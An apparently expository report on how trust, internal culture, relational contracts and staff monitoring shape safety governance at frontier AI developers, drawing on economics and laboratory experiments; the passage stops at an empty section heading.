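# Trust and internal culture in the safety governance of AI developers

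## What trust means inside an AI developer, and which safeguards depend on it

Frontier AI developers build the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are among the largest. Both test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks unaided, and publish policies on what they will do if a test finds one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, one of its two main safety policies, covers the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. OpenAI (2026) published the framework in May and presented it as a response to new legal requirements in California and the European Union.

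Even with such laws, the developer's employees hold most of the evidence about a model's dangers before its release. The executives who decide whether to release it depend on what those employees tell them, as do the directors and outsiders who want to check the decision.

Trust here means the willingness to depend on someone whose conduct one cannot fully check or enforce. Someone who could read every file and punish every lapse would not need to trust anyone. Trust can also be unwise, as when a board takes a dishonest executive at his word instead of asking for the documents.

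Four relations of trust matter inside and around an AI developer.

- Staff trust management not to punish them. An engineer who discovers that a safety test went wrong has to guess what will happen to her if she says so. Retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion or other harm imposed on someone for raising a concern, need not be common to affect that guess.
- Management trusts staff with secrets. Safety researchers often need to see how a model works, and a model's design is among the most valuable things a developer owns. OpenAI gave "breach of trust" as its reason for firing three safety researchers in 2026, ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported, while the three accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety.
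- The board trusts the chief executive's account. Directors work part-time and learn about the company largely from the person they supervise.
- The public trusts an evaluator's report. Readers cannot rerun the tests, and they may not know what the developer has made the evaluator leave out.

These relations can conflict. An employee who warns an outside researcher about a risky model design gives the public better information but also breaks the company's confidence.

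### Six safeguards and the people who can block them

A frontier developer typically has a safety team, a safety framework, a safety committee, a board, an internal reporting channel and some dealings with third-party evaluators. Each depends on certain people passing on certain information, and in each case someone can stop them.

The safety team's job is to find, measure or reduce the risks of its own company's AI systems. It needs the engineers who train a model to explain how they built it and what went wrong, and its own members to report results that might delay a launch. Managers can block this by withholding staff, computing power or access, or they can let the team do its work and then change the assumptions behind its results. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what past disasters can teach AI developers, describes a case at Silicon Valley Bank.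 The bank's risk department ran a stress test that showed the bank's bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates, and responded by altering core assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, depositors rushed to withdraw their money and the bank collapsed.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. OpenAI has two, a policy of May 2026 and the *Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic has the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July. A framework depends on the company to report its test results honestly and to admit when it has broken its own rules. Senior management can withhold the results or the admission. It can also rewrite the policy, sometimes for good reasons. In August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite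 its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was redrafting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the most serious thresholds in it. OpenAI has promised to publish material changes to its May 2026 policy, with its justification, within 30 days, which lets outsiders see a rewrite but doesn't prevent one.

The safety committee uses test results to advise on whether and how to release a model. OpenAI's version, the Safety Advisory Group, is a panel of leaders from across the company. It depends on the safety team to report its findings in full, including any doubts. Under the Preparedness Framework, the group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

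The board can overrule or dismiss the chief executive, which makes it the strongest internal check on paper. But it relies on the chief executive and senior staff to tell it what happened, including what reflects badly on them, and the chief executive has a large say in what reaches it. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Anthropic has owed the trust regular briefings since April 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The trust can also request an outside review of the company's published risk reports, and it must approve the reviewers. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that both the board and the trust must consent if Anthropic wants to go ahead partly because its model adds little to the danger that already exists. The trust still relies on the briefings to know when to use these powers.

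An internal reporting channel lets an employee raise a concern without going through the manager who caused it. The employee has to identify the person or decision behind the problem, and the channel can fail if a manager retaliates or if whoever receives the report does nothing. In March 2026 Anthropic published its policy on reporting breaches of its framework and protecting those who report them. The policy includes a way to ask informally whether something counts as a breach. OpenAI lists employees' reports among the ways it may learn of a safety incident, alongside automated monitoring, user complaints and calls from the press.

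A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that examines a developer's models or safety practices. One example is METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. An evaluator needs the developer to show it the model, answer its questions and let it publish what it found. The developer can deny access or demand redactions (the removal of information from the public report). OpenAI writes that it "may solicit" outside input on its risk assessments, which leaves the choice with the company. Some developers now host embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the company with access close to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce.

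### Why safety work is hard to contract for

Economists analyse delegation as a relationship between a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out and has separate interests and information. Most people at an AI developer are both. The chief executive, for example, is the board's agent and the staff's principal. The company as a whole also acts as an agent for the public, which wants it to be careful.

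The textbook remedy for an agent with its own interests is a contract that pays for results. This works badly for safety, because the desired result is that a catastrophe does not happen. As an invented example, suppose a careless developer runs a 1 in 100 chance of a catastrophe each year and a careful one runs a 1 in 1,000 chance. After five years, the careless developer has a 95% chance of a clean record and the careful one has a 99.5% chance, so a bonus for a clean record would go to nearly everyone. An observer who initially thought a company equally likely to be careless or careful should, after five years without a catastrophe, raise the probability that it is careful from 50% to only about 51%.

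A principal can instead reward visible effort, such as the number of tests run or reports filed, but the people being examined hold the evidence about whether that effort was any good. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety framework and listed several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, which an outsider might have noticed. It had also run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out everything a model can do, so the results might have understated the danger. Outsiders were unlikely to discover this unless Anthropic disclosed it. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and readers had to rely mostly on its word. The disclosure counts in Anthropic's favour, but a developer that hid the same lapses would have looked better.

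An incomplete contract cannot state in advance, in terms a court could enforce, what must be done in every situation. Safety frameworks are not legal contracts, but they have the same gap. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerned AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could refer to the pace at which AI systems improve or to the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic specified the former in April 2026. Other gaps are deliberate. OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold partly through a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". That may well be sensible, since passing a fixed test does not prove a model safe, but it leaves an outsider who disagrees with no clear breach to point to. Where terms cannot be enforced, the parties rely on what economists call relational contracts, understandings that last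 only while both sides value their future dealings more than the gain from breaking them.

### Safety culture and psychological safety

The nuclear industry met a similar problem in the 1980s. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. People used the term widely and loosely, so the group's later report, the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), known as INSAG-4, defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that questions of nuclear safety come before all else and get "the attention warranted by their significance". For AI developers, the equivalent is the shared habits and priorities that determine how much weight safety gets in daily work.

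The panel divided the concept into a framework that management must provide and the way staff respond to it. It considered good procedures essential but insufficient if people followed them mechanically. Much of the report concerns incentives. The panel advised managers not to base rewards on output alone, and to discipline gross negligence, but never in a way that leads people to conceal errors. It expected every plant manager to claim to do all this already, so it proposed signs that a visitor could look for, such as whether staff keep to a procedure when a quicker method is available, or how managers talk to staff who are worried about a delayed restart.

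Psychological safety is the narrower belief, shared within a team, that members can admit mistakes and raise concerns without being punished. The idea owes most to Amy Edmondson's research. Kroll and colleagues treat it as central to safety because communication failures recur in the history of disasters, but they also stress its limits. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, a few engineers warned repeatedly against launching in the cold, and the launch went ahead anyway. Kroll and colleagues argue that permission to object changes the outcome only where the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat certain objections as decisive.

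### The dispute over rules and culture

People who study AI developers disagree about how far safety can depend on culture. David Manheim, an AI risk researcher, argues in a preprint on AI safety culture that most other safety measures depend on culture. If employees do not care about safety, they will treat procedures as boxes to tick and regulators as an obstacle. Fraudulent companies have passed audits, and carmakers have cheated on emissions tests. If employees do care, they will want to know what they have missed, which makes the same audits and standards useful.

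Manheim is not optimistic that AI developers will easily build a safety culture. Pilots and plant operators face the hazards of their work themselves and prepare for them with checklists and drills. The worst risks of AI are rare or still in the future, they fall mostly on other people, and experts disagree about what they are, so developers have little to rehearse. The field also took its habits from universities, where few researchers expect their work to be dangerous, and from start-ups, where people value speed. He suggests that risk analysis, audits and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) might serve in place of checklists and drills.

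The opposing view is that relying on culture lets companies escape enforceable rules. Kroll and colleagues report critics' arguments that firms use self-regulation to delay or weaken oversight, and that without enforcement it declines into "symbolic compliance", in which a company adopts voluntary codes and carries on as before. Their paper gives culture a large role but is close to the critics on the most important point. It holds that a firm may constrain itself where safety serves its long-term interest, as when it guards against data loss, but that outside constraints are needed where safety runs against its interests.

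Culture is hard to observe, which does not help Manheim's case. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers' published policies on several criteria, including culture. One developer scored 12% on culture. Its marks for leadership rested on a few statements, including an acknowledgement that AI could pose catastrophic risks, which any company could write. A low score may reflect a poor culture or just a short policy document.

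The IAEA's nuclear panel put legislation at the top of its scheme, followed by regulators with the staff, money and powers to act without interference. It expected good habits inside a plant to develop under pressure from both, and did not see culture as a replacement for law. AI developers wrote their first frameworks under far less law and regulation, although *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes a shift from voluntary commitments towards specific requirements.

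Part of this disagreement is factual, and the records of particular companies can provide evidence. If Manheim is right, a developer with detailed rules and indifferent staff will comply only superficially, and outside inspectors will struggle to detect it. The critics expect that even a developer with sincere staff will drop a burdensome promise when a rival pulls ahead, unless someone outside the company can enforce it.

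## How economists model trust: promises that no court enforces

Economists have a simple account of when a company will keep a burdensome promise that nobody outside it can enforce. It starts from a game that David Kreps used in a 1990 chapter on corporate culture. One player decides whether to trust a second. If she doesn't, both get 0. If she does, the second player can honour her trust, which gives each of them 1, or betray it, which gives him 2 and her −1.

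If they play only once, he does better by betraying her. She foresees this and refuses to trust him, so both get 0 when they could have had 1. They can do better if they expect to play every year and she will trust him only until he first betrays her. By betraying her, he then gains 1 this year but loses 1 in every later year. If he cares enough about those later years, he will honour her trust, and she is right to give it.

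This is a relational contract in its simplest form. *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) describes firms as "riddled" with such agreements, including unwritten understandings between bosses and subordinates about promotion and dismissal. Each party only needs to see for itself whether the other kept its word, so they can base the agreement on things they could never prove to a judge, such as whether a manager gave a warning a fair hearing.

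### The condition for keeping a promise

Gibbons and Henderson (2012) put the game in a general form in *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities*. Suppose a company promises its safety team a share of its computing power every year, as OpenAI did with one team in 2023, and the team in return works hard and reports problems candidly. The company gets C in a year when it keeps the promise, D in the year it breaks the promise, and P in each year after that, once the team has stopped cooperating. D is larger than C, which is larger than P. Compared with this year, the company gives next year a weight of δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, the year after that a weight of δ², and so on.

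Keeping the promise indefinitely is worth

C + δC + δ²C + … = C + [δ/(1 − δ)] × C

Breaking it now is worth

D + δP + δ²P + … = D + [δ/(1 − δ)] × P

The company keeps the promise if the first total is at least as large as the second. Writing G for the one-time gain from breaking it, D − C, and rearranging gives

G ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × (C − P)

The left side is the temptation. On the right, C − P is how much more the relationship is worth than the fallback each year, and δ/(1 − δ) is the sum of the reduced weights on all later years. In Kreps's game, G and C − P are both 1, so the second player honours trust if δ is at least one half.

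Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company would gain 50 by taking the computing power back for a product launch, and that its relationship with the team is worth 10 more per year than the fallback.

| Case | δ | Gain from breaking the promise (G) | Yearly value over the fallback | Value of the future | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 50 | 10 | 90 | Keeps the promise |
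| Less weight on the future | 0.8 | 50 | 10 | 40 | Breaks it |
| Bigger prize | 0.9 | 100 | 10 | 90 | Breaks it |
| Better fallback | 0.9 | 50 | 5 | 45 | Breaks it |

The multiplier δ/(1 − δ) is 9 at δ = 0.9 but only 4 at δ = 0.8, so a modest drop in δ more than halves the value of the future. Impatience lowers δ, and so does the chance that the relationship will end anyway. A company that gives next year a weight of 0.95, but sees a 15% chance that the team will no longer exist by then, has a δ of about 0.81 and breaks the promise.

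In the "bigger prize" case, the company is as patient as before and values the team just as much, but the computing power has become more useful elsewhere. Promises about safety are vulnerable to this kind of change because the computing power and time they use become more valuable as AI products earn more.

The company was not necessarily lying when it made the promise. Gibbons and Henderson show that two parties who know the temptation may jump one day can still sensibly cooperate until it does. The parties can also scale the promise down in years of high temptation and restore it later. The evidence for this comes from price-fixing. Firms that collude to keep prices high gain most from undercutting each other when demand is strong, and Rotemberg and Saloner found in 1986 that profit margins in a variety of industries were indeed smaller in booms. As price-fixing shows, a relational contract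 can also work against the public. Another example is an auditor who goes easy on a client to keep its business.

### Fallbacks, ownership and law

In the last row of the table, the company finds a contractor who can do passable safety testing. Working with its own team is still better, but losing the team's cooperation now costs the company only 5 a year instead of 10, so the company breaks its promise. Baker and colleagues prove a similar result, that a mediocre market can prevent a more efficient firm from existing because anyone who breaks a promise inside the firm can fall back on the market.

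Their main result is that ownership of the product affects how much a buyer gains by breaking a promise to pay for it. An employer who refuses to pay a promised bonus still owns what the employee made. An independent contractor can keep the product until the buyer pays something for it, so the buyer gains less by cheating on a large bonus. The drawback of independence is that the contractor has a reason to put effort into making the product attractive to other buyers. A safety team is in the employee's position. The company already owns the team's tools and findings, and executives keep formal authority (the right to decide) over the computers they have promised the team.

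The team can also break its side of the bargain by hiding a result or leaking a secret. Baker and colleagues therefore add together the two sides' temptations to break the bargain and compare the total with the combined value to both of continuing the relationship. How that value is split doesn't matter, because a fixed payment at the start can shift value from one side to the other.

A company has more to lose by breaking a promise if it made that promise to everyone. Levin compares commitments to a whole workforce with separate commitments to individuals or groups, and finds that collective commitments may motivate people more but leave the company less room to change course. If engineers in every department would lose faith in management over a broken promise to the safety team, the company risks more than that team's goodwill. In his 2003 model of relational incentives, the value of the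 continuing relationship limits how large a reward anyone can credibly promise. When effort is hidden, the best scheme pays one of two amounts, depending on whether the result passes a threshold.

Watson (2021) points out in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* that almost all contracts rely on both outside enforcement and self-enforcement. In the "bigger prize" case, a legal penalty of 20 would cut the gain from breaking the promise from 100 to 80. The future is worth 90 to the company, so it would keep its word even though the penalty is much smaller than the prize. This supports the critics who want outside constraints on AI developers, and suggests that even fairly weak ones could help.

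But law can also weaken a relational contract. Suppose the same law guaranteed a minimum amount of testing whatever happened to the team, which reduced the yearly value of the team's cooperation from 10 to 8. Future cooperation would then be worth 72, less than the temptation of 80, and the promise would fail again. Baker and colleagues found something similar in earlier work on pay, where informal agreements survived only if the formal alternative was bad enough. Whether a law strengthens a company's promises depends on which of the two effects is larger.

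### Credibility and clarity

The discussion so far has assumed that both sides know exactly what counts as keeping the promise. Gibbons and Henderson think this is often unrealistic. They distinguish credibility, whether others believe you will keep your promise, from clarity, whether they understand what you promised. The condition above deals only with credibility.

Their best example of a failure of clarity is First Boston, an American investment bank that Credit Suisse took control of. For two years the whole industry did poorly. First Boston's bonuses were low, like its rivals', and the arrangement held. In the third year First Boston did better than before but worse than its competitors. Credit Suisse understood the policy as pay for performance, so it raised bonuses, but not to its rivals' level. The bankers thought the policy was to match the market, and many prominent ones left.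 Both policies had called for the same payments in the first two years, so neither side had reason to notice the disagreement.

Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment, faced a similar ambiguity and resolved it differently. For decades it had paid its workers in Cleveland large discretionary bonuses. Then it expanded abroad and lost so much money there that the company as a whole made a loss, while Cleveland's earnings were at record levels. Nobody had needed to ask before whether a fair bonus depended on Cleveland's profits or the company's. Lincoln based the bonuses on Cleveland's profits and borrowed money to pay them.

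A promise to give a safety team "the resources it needs" is vague enough to cause this kind of dispute. The team may take it to include the newest chips in the weeks before a launch, when the product teams want them most, while management may have meant enough on average over the year. If the team then gets nothing for two months, it will think management broke the promise, but management will attribute the gap to a busy quarter.

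Permission to stop work requires even more shared understanding. At Toyota, a worker who sees a problem can pull a cord that alerts a supervisor and may stop the whole assembly line. Workers have to know which problems justify pulling it and what will happen to them if they are wrong. Supervisors have to distinguish an honest mistake from an attempt to avoid work. Gibbons and Henderson call this relational knowledge, as distinct from knowing how to do one's own job. It is hard to acquire, partly because people in a relationship that is going well don't see what betrayal or punishment would look like. Staff at an AI developer where no one has ever delayed a launch have this difficulty, because they can read that they are allowed to object but have never seen anyone do it.

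### Culture as a principle for what no rule foresaw

Kreps's chapter tried to explain culture in these terms. When a situation arises that nobody foresaw in a contract or rulebook, it is not obvious what keeping faith requires. A company can deal with this by adopting a principle simple enough that people can apply it to new situations and check afterwards whether it was followed. For Kreps, corporate culture is partly that principle and partly how the company communicates it. It lets subordinates judge in advance how the organisation will react, and they can trust their superiors to the extent that the superiors stick to it.

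This gives a reason to follow a principle even where it works badly. Suppose a developer has a principle of delaying a launch whenever its safety staff have a serious unanswered question. Some delays will be wasteful. But if management makes an exception whenever it thinks a delay is wasteful, staff can no longer tell an exception from a betrayal, and the principle stops being a useful guide.

Kreps also asked how a reputation can survive the people who earned it, and his answer was to attach it to something they can sell. Imagine a manager who buys a respected company name for a price p, runs the business for one year and then sells the name. If he honours his customers' trust, he earns 1 and gets p back. If he betrays it, he earns 2, but the name becomes worthless. He behaves well as long as p is more than 1, even though he will be gone next year. By the same reasoning, an executive who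 plans to leave soon but owns a large stake in the company still has some reason to protect its name. This works only if buyers and investors care about the promise being kept. A company name known for good products may keep its value even after the company has broken its word to a safety team.

Kreps acknowledged that economists lacked the tools to model the unforeseen properly. Gibbons, Grieder and colleagues (2022) later tested his idea in the laboratory. In *Building an Equilibrium*, pairs of buyers and sellers reached a non-binding agreement before trading in conditions that would change in some unknown way. Pairs who agreed on a broad principle did better after the change than pairs who agreed on a narrow rule. But when the experimenters nudged more pairs into writing principles, these pairs coordinated on quality at first, then fell into conflict over price, and did no better in the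 long run. The pairs who came up with principles on their own may have understood each other better to begin with. This is a reason to doubt that a company will achieve much just by publishing a set of values.

### Rewarding what can be measured

A company can also undermine care without breaking any promise, through the way it pays people. Economic theory recommended paying people for results, yet most employees receive a fixed wage, even in jobs where good measures of output exist. Earlier models explained this by people's dislike of risky pay. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) proposed a different reason, that most jobs consist of several tasks and only some of them can be measured.

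In their model, an employee divides her effort between tasks, and how burdensome she finds the work depends on her total effort. She is willing to do a certain amount without any bonus. Say an engineer works 40 hours a week, and her manager wants her to spend 30 hours on new features and 10 on looking for ways the product could cause harm. On a fixed salary she gains nothing by changing the split, so she may as well follow it. If the company then adds a bonus for features shipped, she earns more for every hour she moves to features, so she has a reason to move all ten. The company cannot fix this with a matching bonus for looking for harms, because it has no good way to measure that work.

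If the product is worth little without the unmeasured work, the best bonus for the measured work is zero, even if features are easy to count and the engineer doesn't mind risk. The advice of the IAEA's nuclear panel not to base rewards on output alone follows the same logic. The argument's weak point is its assumption that the engineer will put some effort into care when nobody pays her extra for it. If she won't, a fixed wage produces neither features nor care.

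The alternative is to split the job. One employee does the work that is easy to measure and gets a strong bonus, and another does the work that is hard to measure for a fixed salary. This is an economic case for a separate safety team, whose members don't lose money when a launch slips. But safety staff who hold shares in the company, and expect a launch to raise the share price, still have the incentive the split was meant to remove. The split can also discourage product engineers from helping the safety team, because that help is unmeasured and their stronger bonus rewards other work.

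### Whether the theory explains too much

An obvious objection to the relational contract model is that it can explain any behaviour, because one can always say afterwards that the temptation was small enough for the company to keep its promise or large enough for the company to break it. Inferring G from the company's behaviour therefore doesn't explain that behaviour.

Knowing the numbers would not entirely remove the difficulty, because a repeated game usually has many equilibria (patterns of behaviour in which nobody gains by changing only their own part). In the table's starting case, the company and the team can cooperate for ever, but it is just as stable for the team to expect betrayal and share nothing, because the company then gains nothing by keeping its promises. *Cultural Contingency and Economic Function* makes the general point that payoffs alone may not settle what people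 initially expect of each other. People may look to whatever stands out, such as a custom or an earlier case. Two AI developers with the same temptations could therefore have quite different levels of trust.

Despite this serious limit, the theory still predicts that a promise will not last if the gain from breaking it is clearly larger than the value of future cooperation and neither law nor conscience holds the company back. Researchers can test this where they set the payoffs themselves or observe them independently, and Gibbons and Henderson collect studies that do so.

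- On patience, Dal Bó varied the probability that a laboratory game would continue for another round, and people cooperated more when it was higher.
- On the temptation, Brown and Serra-Garcia let some borrowers in an experiment reinvest money they had failed to repay. Borrowers who could do this defaulted more often in the early rounds, and the volume of lending fell.
- On the fallback, McMillan and Woodruff studied firms in Vietnam in the 1990s. Suppliers gave customers more time to pay when there were few similar suppliers nearby, so that a customer who cheated had fewer places to go.

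The closest parallel to a rising prize comes from oil. Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin studied 161 countries between 1960 and 2006, a period in which governments nationalised foreign-owned oil assets 98 times. Governments were more likely to seize the assets when the oil price was high and when political institutions were weak. The researchers compared each country with itself over time, so the result doesn't just reflect some governments being less trustworthy than others.

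Gibbons and Henderson call this evidence illustrative, and it comes from settings quite unlike a safety team. An AI developer's accounts don't show G or δ. A fair test would name in advance the events that should raise the temptation to break a promise, such as a rival's launch or a large funding round, and check whether promises fail more often after them. With a handful of companies and a few years of history, the results will be suggestive at best. Gibbons and Henderson also count autonomy, status and the sense of making a difference as payoffs. These are even harder to observe than money, and probably matter a great deal to people who chose to work on safety.

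### Whether calculated reliance is trust

Oliver Williamson, one of the founders of the economics of organisations, argued in *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization* (1993) that calling a commercial relationship trusting is "redundant at best and can be misleading" when the parties have good safeguards. In his view, someone who relies on a partner because she has worked out that he wouldn't gain by cheating is taking a sensible risk rather than trusting him. Williamson wanted to keep the word "trust" for close personal relations in which people don't calculate, and he called calculative trust a contradiction in terms.

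Gibbons and Henderson largely concede the point. They say their argument is entirely about consequences, and they would rather call the result "assurance". Reich-Graefe (2014), in *Calculative trust*, takes the opposite view, that trust is inescapably calculative. *Calculative Trust and Interfirm Contracts* treats expected future gains as one source of trust and past experience as another. People can also calculate when deciding whom to trust and then stop, as when they choose a doctor carefully and afterwards take her advice without checking every prescription.

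Trust, in the broader sense of a willingness to depend on someone, can rest on a calculation about that person's incentives or on a belief that the person is decent, and the two can lead people to behave differently. An engineer who speaks up only because she has calculated that retaliation would do management too much harm should reconsider whenever the company's incentives change, and a new monitoring system should trouble her only if it changes the odds of retaliation. If she speaks up because she believes her managers are decent people who think the same of her, she may keep that belief for some time after the incentives have shifted, and she may take the monitoring as an insult.

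## Does monitoring destroy trust? The experiments on control

An employee who takes monitoring as an insult can respond by doing less of the work that nobody can check. Economists call the lost effort or goodwill the hidden cost of control. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) is the best-known attempt to measure it, using a laboratory game played by students in Zurich.

### The game and its results

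The game pairs two people who never learn each other's identity. The agent starts with 120 points and the principal with none. The agent decides how many points to give up, and the principal receives two for each one. A transfer of 40 points therefore leaves them with 80 each. The transfer stands for effort at work, which benefits the employer more than it burdens the employee.

Before the agent chooses, the principal decides whether to impose a minimum. If she doesn't, he can give anything from 0 to 120 points. If she does, he has to give at least 5, 10 or 20, depending on the session. Imposing the minimum costs her nothing. A selfish agent gives as little as he can, so a principal who expects selfishness should always impose it. The two will not deal with each other again, so under the model of relational contracts the agent has no reason to exceed the minimum.

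Before learning the principal's decision, each agent stated two transfers, one that would apply if she imposed the minimum and one that would apply if she didn't.

| Minimum | Mean transfer with control | Mean transfer without control | Principals who imposed the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 25.1 | 26% |
| 10 | 17.5 | 23.0 | 29% |
| 20 | 25.4 | 26.7 | 48% |

The lowest minimum reduced transfers the most. It cut the average by half, so a principal who imposed it could expect about 24 points instead of 50. When the minimum was 20, average transfers were almost the same whether or not the principal imposed it, and the difference was not statistically significant. Most principals seem to have anticipated some of this, since a majority left the agent free in every version of the experiment. Those who did impose a minimum tended to expect less from agents in the first place.

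Falk and Kosfeld also asked agents how they felt about being controlled. Most of those who gave less under control said they saw it as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom to choose. Another version of the game helps to separate these two reasons. In it, the experimenters set a minimum of 10 and the principal had no say. Agents were as restricted as before, but they gave more than agents whose principal had chosen the same minimum. So the loss of freedom cannot be the whole explanation; agents were also reacting to the principal's decision.

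### What the agent might infer

One explanation is that control reveals a low opinion of the agent. In a 2003 model by Bénabou and Tirole, the principal knows something the agent doesn't, such as how unpleasant a task is or how likely he is to succeed at it. A manager who offers an unusually large bonus therefore gives the employee reason to suspect that something is wrong with the job, or that she doubts him. This fits a new employee with an experienced boss better than it fits Falk and Kosfeld's game, where the principal knows nothing about the stranger she is paired with. A 2008 model by Ellingsen and Johannesson fits the game more closely. In it, people want others to think well of them, and care most about the opinion of people they respect. A principal who imposes a minimum shows that she expects little of the agent. She may also lose some of his respect, which leaves him with less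 to gain from impressing her.

In Sliwka's 2007 model of norms, some people are always selfish, some are always fair, and a third group does what it thinks most people do. If the principal knows more than the agent about how people usually behave, her choice to trust or control him suggests whether most people are fair or selfish, and an agent in the third group follows suit. Control can therefore make him behave selfishly even if he doesn't feel insulted. For example, a newcomer to a research team who finds that every test result needs two signatures may conclude that people there fudge their results.

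The third, older explanation comes from Frey, who argued in 1993 that employer and employee have an unwritten understanding that each will treat the other better than the contract requires. Close monitoring breaks that understanding, and the employee responds by no longer treating the employer better than required. Frey expected this in personal working relationships, and much less in distant, anonymous ones.

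All three explanations fit the finding that a minimum does less harm when the principal didn't choose it. They are otherwise hard to tell apart, partly because agents might punish a principal who controls them or reward one who could have controlled them and chose not to, and either would produce a gap between controlled and free agents. Burdin, Halliday and Landini, in *The hidden benefits of abstaining from control*, tried to separate punishment, reward and the desire for autonomy by comparing control by the principal with control by a third party. As their title suggests, some of the apparent harm from control may be the loss of a reward for restraint. If so, an employer who has made a point of trusting her staff would lose more by starting to monitor them than one who has always monitored her staff would lose by continuing.

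### Later attempts to repeat the result

Later experiments usually found that some people give less when controlled, but they much less often reproduced the larger finding that control leaves the principal worse off.

In the most thorough test, *Hidden costs of control*, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) ran the versions with minimums of 5 and 10 four more times, with 476 subjects from different student populations. They largely confirmed that hidden costs exist, but in most cases the costs were too small to cancel out what the principal gained by forcing the least generous agents to give something. They also repeated a questionnaire from the original study that asked people how motivated they would be in various imaginary jobs with and without control. The answers closely resembled the original ones, even though behaviour in the game did not. Staff surveys about a new monitoring system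 are therefore likely to overstate its effect on work.

FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in a database of replications, lists only this study and records its outcome as "mixed". Kessler and Leider's *Finding the Cost of Control* (2013) summarises other attempts. Hagemann found in 2007 that control reduced transfers by 5.3 points on average, which was not statistically significant. But he had only 30 agents in each version, and the original study had found a gap of 5.5 with 72 agents at the equivalent minimum, so his result looks more like the same effect in a smaller sample than a contradiction. He also found that free agents gave more when the instructions described control as the power to "force" a transfer, and suspected that the original wording had hinted at the answer the experimenters wanted. Schnedler and Vadovic found in 2011 that many agents resented control but that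 average transfers under it were, if anything, slightly higher.

Agents in these experiments respond to control in very different ways, which the average doesn't show. Many give exactly the minimum when controlled and more than the minimum when free, while others give nothing unless they have to. Whether control benefits the principal depends on how many of each there are, and that mix differs between student populations, which helps to explain the mixed results.

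### When control backfires

Kessler and Leider wanted to find out when control hurts the principal. Their subjects played a similar game 20 times with changing partners. The minimum was only 4 points out of 120. Before each round, the players could make a non-binding agreement that whoever became the agent would transfer 40, which would leave both with 80. This let the experimenters compare pairs who had established a norm of generosity with pairs who hadn't.

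They also varied how control came about. In some versions one player could impose the minimum alone, and in others both had to choose it. Sometimes the players knew who would be the agent when they decided. At other times they didn't, so a player who chose control might be subject to it.

Control left the principal worse off only when four conditions held together.

- The agent already had a norm of giving generously.
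- One side imposed the control alone, and it restricted only the other side.
- The control was too weak to compel much effort.
- The agent was someone who didn't impose control himself when he was the principal.

If any of these was missing, the principal did no worse by controlling. She did better if there was no norm of generosity to damage, or if both players had agreed to the restriction. The same researchers had earlier studied four games between equals, where both players chose how much effort to make and any minimum applied to both. A minimum raised effort or made no difference in three of them.

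Kessler and Leider point out that employers in many developed countries used more supervisors per employee in 1995 than in 1960, which would be strange if control usually backfired. This is weak evidence, because firms can make the same mistake for a long time. But the four conditions explain how control could be common and still do harm in some workplaces. An AI developer's safety team could easily be one of those workplaces. Its members often chose the work because they care about it, managers set the rules without them, and some rules, such as having to sign a promise not to leak, prevent very little.

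The fourth condition may have the opposite effect. Many safety researchers want AI developers to protect their models better against theft. If people don't resent controls they would impose themselves, these researchers might accept strict security more readily than their colleagues.

### The call centre

In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) studied employees who could cheat at their jobs, unlike students in an experiment who give away points and break no rule if they give nothing. They worked with a company that raised money for charities by telephone from 16 sites. Employees earned more when more of the people they called promised to donate, so they could inflate their pay by recording promises that nobody had made. The company checked for this by phoning some of the supposed donors.

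The researchers had the company withhold some of what these checks found, so employees at some sites saw fewer false claims being caught and had reason to think the company was checking less. The company kept making the calls, so the researchers could measure how much people cheated when they thought they were less likely to be caught.

A significant share of employees cheated more when monitoring seemed weaker, as economists' "rational cheater" model predicts. In that model, people shirk whenever the benefit exceeds the expected cost. But a substantial share did not respond to the change at all. Those who cheated more tended to think the company treated its staff badly.

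This shows that monitoring can prevent real misconduct, but it doesn't refute Falk and Kosfeld. The call centre didn't announce any new checks, so employees had no new reason to feel distrusted. It also didn't tell them that it was checking less, so it got no credit for trusting them more. The experiment therefore tested the deterrent effect of monitoring without the message that a decision to monitor can send. Both effects can operate in the same workplace, and employees' view of the company seems to influence both. Treating employees well may reduce how much monitoring a company needs, but the call centre study can't prove this. The researchers varied only the monitoring, and people inclined to cheat may also be inclined to complain about their employer.

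### Strict minimums and weak ones

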